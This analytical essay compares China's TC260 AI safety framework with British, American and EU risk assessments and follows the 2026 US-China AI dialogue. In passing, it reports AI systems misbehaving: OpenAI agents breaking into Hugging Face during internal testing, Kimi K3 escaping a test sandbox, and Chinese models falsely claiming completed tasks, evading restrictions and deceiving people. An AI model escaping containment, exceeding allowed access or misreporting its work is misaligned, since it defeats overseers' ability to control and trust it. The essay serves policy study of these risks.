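China's priorities differ most from Western assessments on labour. TC260 has treated falling demand for workers as an AI risk since version 2.0 of its framework. American intelligence agencies expect AI's impact on all industries to grow in the coming years, but the passage containing this forecast is about economic and military advantage and doesn't mention jobs.

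Scientists outside government do tend to include labour among AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers it as a "systemic" risk of general-purpose AI. The report's three classes of risk (systemic risks, malicious use and malfunctions) are close to TC260's derivative, application and inherent risks respectively. The main difference for this comparison is that Bengio's group counts loss of control as a malfunction, while TC260 counts escape from human control as a derivative risk. The group doesn't speak for governments, so the similarity is evidence about experts' views.

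### Cyberattack: the same danger, with different attackers

Governments agree most clearly about AI and cyberattacks. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), AI can automate attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry. TC260 makes nearly the same points in version 3.0. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the UK register to Parliament, said that AI gives criminals new ways to attack (Defence Online, 2026).

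Chinese and Western officials disagree about who the attacker is. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American government, business and infrastructure networks. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, named China, Russia and Iran among the states targeting essential services. Computer Weekly reported that his agency had dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the first five months of 2026, and that it expects attackers to be using AI to exploit known weaknesses by 2028. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has presented American models as the danger to Chinese infrastructure.

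This limits how useful the agreement is. Two governments that fear the same technique could share advice on defending a power grid, but they would find it much harder to share details of the weaknesses in their own grids, because each suspects the other of looking for those weaknesses.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework also covers attacks that an AI agent starts by itself, whereas the British guide discusses AI as something that helps human attackers.

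### Weapons: restricting the data or testing the model

TC260's main measure against weapons misuse is to keep sensitive material out of training data. European regulators start from what the finished model can do. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample safety framework that largely follows the EU code's chapter on safety and security. Under it, a company would:

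- define levels of risk according to a model's capabilities, with safeguards for each level
- estimate when its models may reach the higher levels
- evaluate models at set points during development and deployment, using the best available methods to bring out their abilities
- leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimate a model

The sample also includes reports on each model, reporting of serious incidents and protection for staff who raise concerns.

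The European approach seems better suited to this danger, because a test can show what a model has learned from the data that remains. Data selection is still useful when a model hides its abilities from testers, so the two measures would work better together than either alone.

The British register classifies the weapons themselves as the hazard. It has three entries for CBRN attacks, the worst of which the government rates as catastrophic. Emergency planners need to know how many hospital beds an attack would fill, which doesn't depend on whether the attackers learned their chemistry from a chatbot or a library. But the rating doesn't measure how much the chatbot helped, which AI regulators need to know.

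### Loss of control: more attention from legislators than from security agencies

In the West, loss of control over AI appears mostly in rules and proposals for AI companies. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists the EU code, California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Apollo also finds that the policymakers behind these measures lack a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means.

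National security assessments cover loss of control in much less detail. American intelligence agencies write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful human engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment. The rest of their section on AI is mostly about its uses, advanced chips and competition with China. The section does not describe systems that copy themselves, deceive their testers or resist being shut down, all of which TC260's framework covers.

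In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. Jarvis replied that the department's AI risk register already included such scenarios and that the national register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, but he didn't promise that the next edition would include loss of control. That edition, published in July, added entries on cyberattacks, digital failures and interference in democracy, but not on loss of control. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) pointed to the AI Security Institute, which the government set up to study the risks of the most advanced models.

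The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which it defines as long-term challenges that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. It complements the register, which focuses on acute risks such as floods and terrorist attacks. The chronic label fits job losses or a slow increase in disinformation, but it fits loss of control poorly because a system that broke out of a company's network could do most of its damage in a few days. The government asks officials to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, which would cover an AI-assisted cyberattack. An attack by an AI system that nobody had instructed would be harder to classify.

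China's emergency plan leaves a similar gap because it has no separate class for AI. In both countries, publications about AI describe loss of control in more detail than emergency plans do.

Researchers have gone further than either government. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

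### Whose political order needs protection?

Ideological security is the most obviously Chinese entry in the Framework, but Western governments also worry about AI's effect on politics. The UK's National Risk Register now has an entry on interference in democratic processes, which covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked material and "deterioration of the online information space", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The 2023 edition had already warned that AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*.

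Some of this resembles TC260's entry on cognitive warfare. Both governments fear that foreigners will use AI to turn their citizens against each other. But the British entry is meant to protect a process in which voters can remove the government, while ideological security is meant to protect the Party's official beliefs. A truthful criticism by a Chinese citizen can threaten those beliefs as much as a foreign forgery can.

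The United States went in the opposite direction from Britain in 2026. The Standing reports that the US threat assessment left out the earlier analysis of foreign election interference, and that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress the agencies had found no evidence of foreign threats to the November midterms. The assessment's table of contents has no heading on elections. The two Western allies therefore differ, and comparing China only with the United States could wrongly suggest that political information is a uniquely Chinese concern.

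### Chips as a security problem on both sides

OhmyNews considers the clause on foreign export controls the most notable in version 3.0 and argues that China sees American technology controls as one of the dangers. No American agency would describe its own export controls as a danger.

American officials do, however, treat chips as a matter of national security. The threat assessment states that advanced chips support the most advanced AI research, that few regions can make them, and that the United States, China and other countries are prioritizing the ability to design and produce them at home. It also warns that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American economic and security advantages, and that China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030.

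Both governments see falling behind as a danger. China fears losing access to chips, software and tools that others control, while the United States fears losing the lead that gives it much of that control. A measure that makes one feel safer, such as a tighter export rule or a large Chinese chip programme, will probably make the other feel less safe. Supply chain security is therefore a poor subject for a joint safety agreement, even though the term could appear in both sides' documents.

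Britain has a similar but milder worry. According to the BBC, the 2023 register warned that AI could reduce the country's economic competitiveness. The 2026 guide lists reliance on global supply chains as a chronic risk.

### Rights, and limits on the state

European law treats some uses of AI by governments as a danger to the public. The AI Act bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them worse in unrelated situations. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

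TC260's Framework has no comparable limit among its risk groups. The state appears as a regulator, a user that has to operate its systems safely, and a possible victim of attack. Version 1.0 warned about systems that profile and discriminate against people, but government surveillance of citizens is not among its entries or the groups that TC260 added for version 3.0.

The contrast is real but limited, because the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments have thus kept some of their most intrusive potential uses of AI outside the Act. The threat assessment and the British register don't limit state use of AI either, although other laws in those countries may.

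China and the EU both address discrimination, so the usual contrast between European rights and Chinese control is too simple here as well. China's chatbot standard includes nine kinds of discrimination and requires test questions on each. The EU code lists non-discrimination among the rights that companies should consider when looking for further systemic risks, but requires no such test. The EU deals with much of the problem in other parts of the AI Act, which regulate AI in areas such as hiring and lending.

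### What the British scores add

The UK government scores each of the register's 95 risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. It bases the scores on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

The scores allow comparisons that a Chinese reader can't make from official documents:

| Event | Likelihood | Period | Impact |
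|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | Five years | Catastrophic |
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | 5–25% | Two years | Moderate |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | 5–25% | Two years | Moderate |

"Moderate" is a technical term here. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the range for the attack on data infrastructure is up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

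The government assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, because they can change quickly, and of other risks over five. If the chance of the cyberattack stayed constant, 5–25 percent over two years would become about 12–51 percent over five. By this calculation, the cyberattack is more likely than the pandemic, although both are in the same likelihood band.

These figures estimate how likely an event is from all causes, and the British government doesn't publish how much of that likelihood comes from AI. A cyberattack could get a higher score because attackers have better AI, a state has become more hostile, or a water company has neglected its computers. Britain is more open than China about which emergencies it fears most, but its public register doesn't show where AI would rank among them.

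### Do Chinese and American experts agree?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Standard that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks". He said the difference was in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

The first half of his claim holds up well for the list of risks. TC260's entries on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control resemble those in the EU code and the international report. In December 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote that views of AI risk were becoming more integrated worldwide and more concerned with the future. One Chinese expert told China Daily that version 2.0 of the framework had brought the country closer to international norms, including the idea of trustworthy AI.

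It is much harder to establish whether experts agree on how serious the risks are. TC260 publishes no probabilities, and American experts disagree among themselves. Tse also works on AI safety between China and the United States, so he probably meets many of the experts most inclined to see a common problem. Other people who might count as experts on AI risk, such as a Chinese censor and an American defence official, might agree on very little.

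The second half of his claim also fits the evidence, but "framing" may understate some of the differences. Chinese documents treat export controls as a danger, while American documents treat them as a policy. OhmyNews draws a sharper contrast, saying that AI risk means technology escaping humans for the United States and technology escaping the order of the state and society for China. Its description of the American view fits the proposals before Congress fairly well, which include audits of developers, shutdown switches and a ban on superintelligence. But it doesn't fit the American threat assessment, which has far more about leadership and chips than about technology escaping humans.

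The article relies on legislative proposals for the American side and an expert framework for the Chinese side. The result is different when experts are compared with experts and governments with governments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who recently left the AI company Anthropic, has warned that people developing advanced AI believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, PTI reported. TC260's experts also write about threats to human survival but give no numbers. In both countries, the main public security document discusses the subject much more briefly and in calmer terms.

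If Hubinger's 10 percent chance of human extinction by AI were spread evenly over the decade, the chance over five years would be slightly more than 5 percent. At that likelihood, and with a catastrophic impact, extinction by AI would fall in the same square of the British risk register's grid as a pandemic, but the register has no such entry. British officials may think the probability is far lower, their method may exclude the scenario as too extreme, or they may have assessed it in an unpublished document. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that many other experts would reject. Still, the difference between his view and the British register is greater than any difference between the Chinese and American lists of risks.

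## Do the warnings of extreme risk shape policy?

The warnings seem sincere and have some influence at home, mainly on rules for AI agents, but when they conflict with development, development usually comes first. Chinese diplomats also use the warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings insincere. The best evidence for this mixed answer is that no published rule appears to stop a Chinese company from releasing the weights of a very capable model before anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities.

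### Three readings

On one reading, the warnings are a real guide for domestic policy. Sheehan and Singer take this view of version 2.0, partly because standards followed version 1.0. Version 3.0 arguably strengthens their case because it includes instructions, such as how to revoke an AI agent's credentials, that are useful to a Chinese bank but not to a foreign diplomat. The reading is weaker for extreme risks, because the standards that followed version 1.0 dealt with matters such as labelling, and a company could comply with them without checking whether its model might help someone build a weapon.

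Sheehan and Singer offer an alternative to their own view, that the warnings mainly serve diplomacy, but they don't name anyone who holds it. The Framework's English versions, its tie to the Global AI Governance Initiative, and its calls for countries to share information about AI threats support this reading. A voluntary text about human survival also requires very little of Beijing, and it can help China look responsible to governments that have no advanced AI industry. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as a way for China to "lead by example" by offering other countries a Chinese approach. At the UN a week later, China urged those countries to spread AI through their economies as it was doing.

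Their main objection is that version 2.0 did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement, as a text written mainly for negotiators probably would have.

The remaining reading is that officials mean the warnings but give development more weight. Sheehan and Singer hold this view as well. It is compatible with their first one, because a text can be meant for domestic readers and its warnings still be outweighed in most domestic policy decisions. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, similarly found that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Officials who believe this have little reason to slow AI development.

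The state's actions are a better test of this reading than version 3.0's description of innovative development as the "first priority". That description looks like strong support, but version 1.0 also gave innovation priority, so it may be a stock phrase that is weak evidence about any particular decision.

### What officials said in September 2026

The most specific statement came on 1 September, when the CAC's Wang Lihong warned about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Models had already done this, so Wang was describing a practical problem for regulators. Wang spoke two weeks before reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the American warnings.

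The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on 15 September. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him urging countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role. He also said Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security, which sounds more cautious than the "first priority" in version 3.0.

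Guo's statement is the better evidence for the diplomatic reading. But he also said that Beijing takes the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously, and those are the Framework's categories. Here the diplomats seem to have borrowed from the domestic experts.

Neither official, as reported, announced a limit on what Chinese companies may build or release.

### Adoption first, safeguards later

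The "AI Plus" plan, which promotes AI in nearly every industry, is working quickly. TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* reported figures from an industry ministry official at a Beijing conference. More than 30 percent of large manufacturers now use AI, and Chinese companies have developed over 400 humanoid robot models since the government began a special manufacturing drive in late 2025. The official promised continued support for breakthroughs in advanced chips and algorithms.

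Wide adoption of AI alone is weak evidence against a sincere concern about extreme risk. Using AI to inspect car parts in a factory does almost nothing to make a model more likely to escape human control. Support for chips and algorithms matters more because it helps companies build stronger models.

The State Council is aiming for more than 70 percent adoption of agents in 2027, but the mandatory safety standard isn't due until around the end of that year, so most users would have agents before the binding rules existed. In 2023, by contrast, the government delayed chatbots until the rules were ready. The Standard presents that delay as proof that China can wait when officials think governance has fallen behind. If so, officials either think governance has kept up with agents or have decided that the drawbacks of waiting are too great.

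### Support for open-weight models

The Chinese government has generally supported open-source models, according to Sheehan and Singer. Chinese developers argue that open-weight models can improve safety because security teams can inspect them, modify them and run them for defence. Hugging Face's response to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents supports this argument. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack. Hugging Face said that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for this work, The Standard reported.

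But nobody can recall a model after release, so a government that put extreme risk first would probably insist on a check beforehand.

If American laboratories meet each new danger first, as Chinese officials might argue, China has some time to watch and prepare, but that time is short and has been shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The estimate at the start of 2025 was six to ten months. TC260 has 18 months to write its mandatory standard for agents, so a danger that appeared in an American model today could reach an open Chinese one well before a new standard was ready.

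### Who can test the most advanced models?

China's plan to develop AI both rapidly and safely depends heavily on testing. Sheehan and Singer think the country's AI policy community is counting on technical standards and model evaluations, which experts can update often and write with companies, to make heavier regulation unnecessary. Poor tests would make the plan much less effective at keeping AI safe.

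In October 2025 they judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks was behind the American one, though they also called the science of measuring such risks immature everywhere. The industry ministry's planned benchmark would add to China's capacity to evaluate risks, but probably not the risks of weapons misuse or loss of control.

Anthropic has called for independent monitors to work inside AI companies. The Standard reported that China has not proposed this and relies on developer duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. An outside tester usually sees a finished model, while a monitor inside the company could also watch training and internal tests. The OpenAI models reached Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

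### What Chinese developers promise

Several Chinese companies describe safety work that goes beyond filtering political content. Mint summarises what three of them say:

- DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments throughout development, along with red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. For agents, it recommends limited permissions, isolation for complex tasks and human approval of significant operations.
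- Alibaba's principles for its Qwen models include reliability, safety, privacy and human oversight.
- Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations.

DeepSeek's advice on agents closely resembles the controls in version 3.0, which is consistent with companies having helped write the Framework. But these are the companies' own descriptions. A safety policy constrains a company only if some test result would make it delay or withhold a model, and in this form the descriptions leave out what a company would do if a test went badly.

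DeepSeek's three-level policy on releasing weights does meet that standard, at least on paper, and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "red lines". Together they show that Chinese experts know how to write a rule about dangerous capabilities. The state has had well over a year to turn some version of the Shanghai framework into a requirement but doesn't appear to have done so, though it issued binding rules on artificial companions in the same period.

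Chinese models also need such rules. Mint reports that in controlled experiments, models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek falsely claimed to have completed tasks, tried to get around restrictions and deceived people.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 is the best available test of whether officials' concern extends to Chinese models. Two findings about it are easy to confuse because both involve Britain's AI Security Institute.

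The institute made the first one with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but better than GLM-5.2, the other Chinese model in the comparison. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't block requests for help with such attacks.

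For the comparison with American models, the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model whose safeguards block the request.

The second finding came in early August from Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm. Its researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment built by the British institute and reached information outside it. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* adds that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites, as some American models had. The escape may reveal as much about the test environment as about the model. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports the researchers'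 warning that other strong models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut.

Moonshot did not immediately comment to Bloomberg or Reuters, and neither agency's report mentions a reaction from a Chinese regulator, though the CAC may have contacted the company privately. In a separate case, Mint reports that Moonshot did begin a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

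Wang Lihong's warning came less than four weeks after Frontier Security's finding. The part about bypassing test environments fits Kimi K3, but the part about attacking real systems fits only the American cases. Chen Yixin's article named American models but no Chinese ones. Officials have therefore described the danger in terms that cover Chinese models, but have not publicly applied those terms to one.

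This is probably the weakest point in the case for the first reading. Kimi K3 was a well-publicised Chinese example of a problem the CAC had decided to warn about, and the government could easily have given Moonshot a public instruction. But that might have embarrassed a company whose success had just impressed the world, at a time when China was criticising American models.

### The new dialogue with the United States

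Talks with Washington are another test, because an agreement could commit Beijing to measures that the Framework only recommends. On 24 September 2026, the Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two economic officials, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, led the dialogue through the same channel that handles tariffs.

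Xi and Trump then agreed in Washington to hold the dialogue regularly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the dialogue was for exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits", and reported a separate agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

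The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table compares how the two governments have described the talks since September.

| Subject | Beijing's account | Washington's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-US AI Dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Topics | Risks and benefits of AI | The same, with out-of-control agents, weapons knowledge and testing before release as examples |
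| Human control | AI should remain under human control | People should take part in any major military decision that involves AI |

The difference over the name is minor. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that Trump claimed Xi liked the term "super intelligence", and that China's Foreign Ministry answered that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry's reply is polite but doesn't adopt the term.

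The last row matters more. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The Chinese readout did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing can therefore accept a specific military limit when it wants to, but here it chose the general phrase about human control. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to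 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen meeting otherwise produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions a few days earlier, and China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures. The next formal round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of 24 November, the dialogue had led to statements of intent but apparently no published rules.

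### What an incident channel would require

A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, gives a good idea of what Beijing might want from the November AI talks with the United States. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It proposes that the two countries first discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have a voice.

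The first proposal would use the Framework's work on grading in diplomacy, which supports both the domestic and the diplomatic readings. This would be difficult because Chinese experts have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. The reporting proposal is more demanding than anything in the Framework because it includes consequences for failing to report.

Foreign experts see the same gaps. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP the real questions are whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing would want to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. Washington could answer only if the American company had told it what happened.

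A working channel would therefore need domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. China's requirement would need to cover models still in internal testing, which its emergency guide for public AI services may not cover.

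Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri argues in the Chinese outlet Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. China's conduct differs most from its warnings on this subject. If the Chinese government agreed to such a duty, it would have to impose it on Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as asking OpenAI to meet it.
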